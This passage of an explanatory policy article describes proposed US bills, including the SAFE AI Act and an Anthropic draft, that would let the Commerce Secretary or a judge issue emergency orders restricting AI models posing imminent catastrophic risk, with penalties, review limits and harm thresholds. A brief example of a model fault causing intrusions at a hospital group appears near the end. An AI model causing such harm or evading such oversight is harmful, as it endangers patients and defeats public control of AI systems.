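4. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it on new findings. The developer can now challenge it in the federal trial court in Washington.

Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and willful violations could lead to ten years in prison. A judge would have to enforce the order against a violator without considering irreparable harm. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, the order would also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained substantially on its output, which a hurried temporary restraining order might not cover.

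An emergency order would be much faster than a lawsuit, but for up to 45 days a developer could not ask a court whether the Secretary had any evidence, though it could still argue that the law itself was unconstitutional. Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War gives good reason to worry about that delay, because one judge found that officials had used a security label to punish a critic. As a safeguard, the bill would bar all other federal officials, including the president, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department therefore could not use export controls for that purpose, as it might have done when it made Anthropic withdraw two models in June.

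Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would have a judge in Washington decide whether to issue an emergency order, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). This would protect companies better but would probably delay an order by at least a day or two. The SAFE AI Act would give the power to the Secretary of Commerce almost as soon as it passes, but Hashim and colleagues note that most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. The Secretary might therefore have to decide on emergency orders before the new evaluators could advise on them.

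Both the July FRONTIER bill and Anthropic's draft require an imminent danger that threatens more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026)). Two intrusions at one hospital group would probably not qualify unless the fault was spreading. The hospitals would still have to notify the company's lawyers by 10 a.m. on Tuesday and ask a judge for a temporary restraining order.
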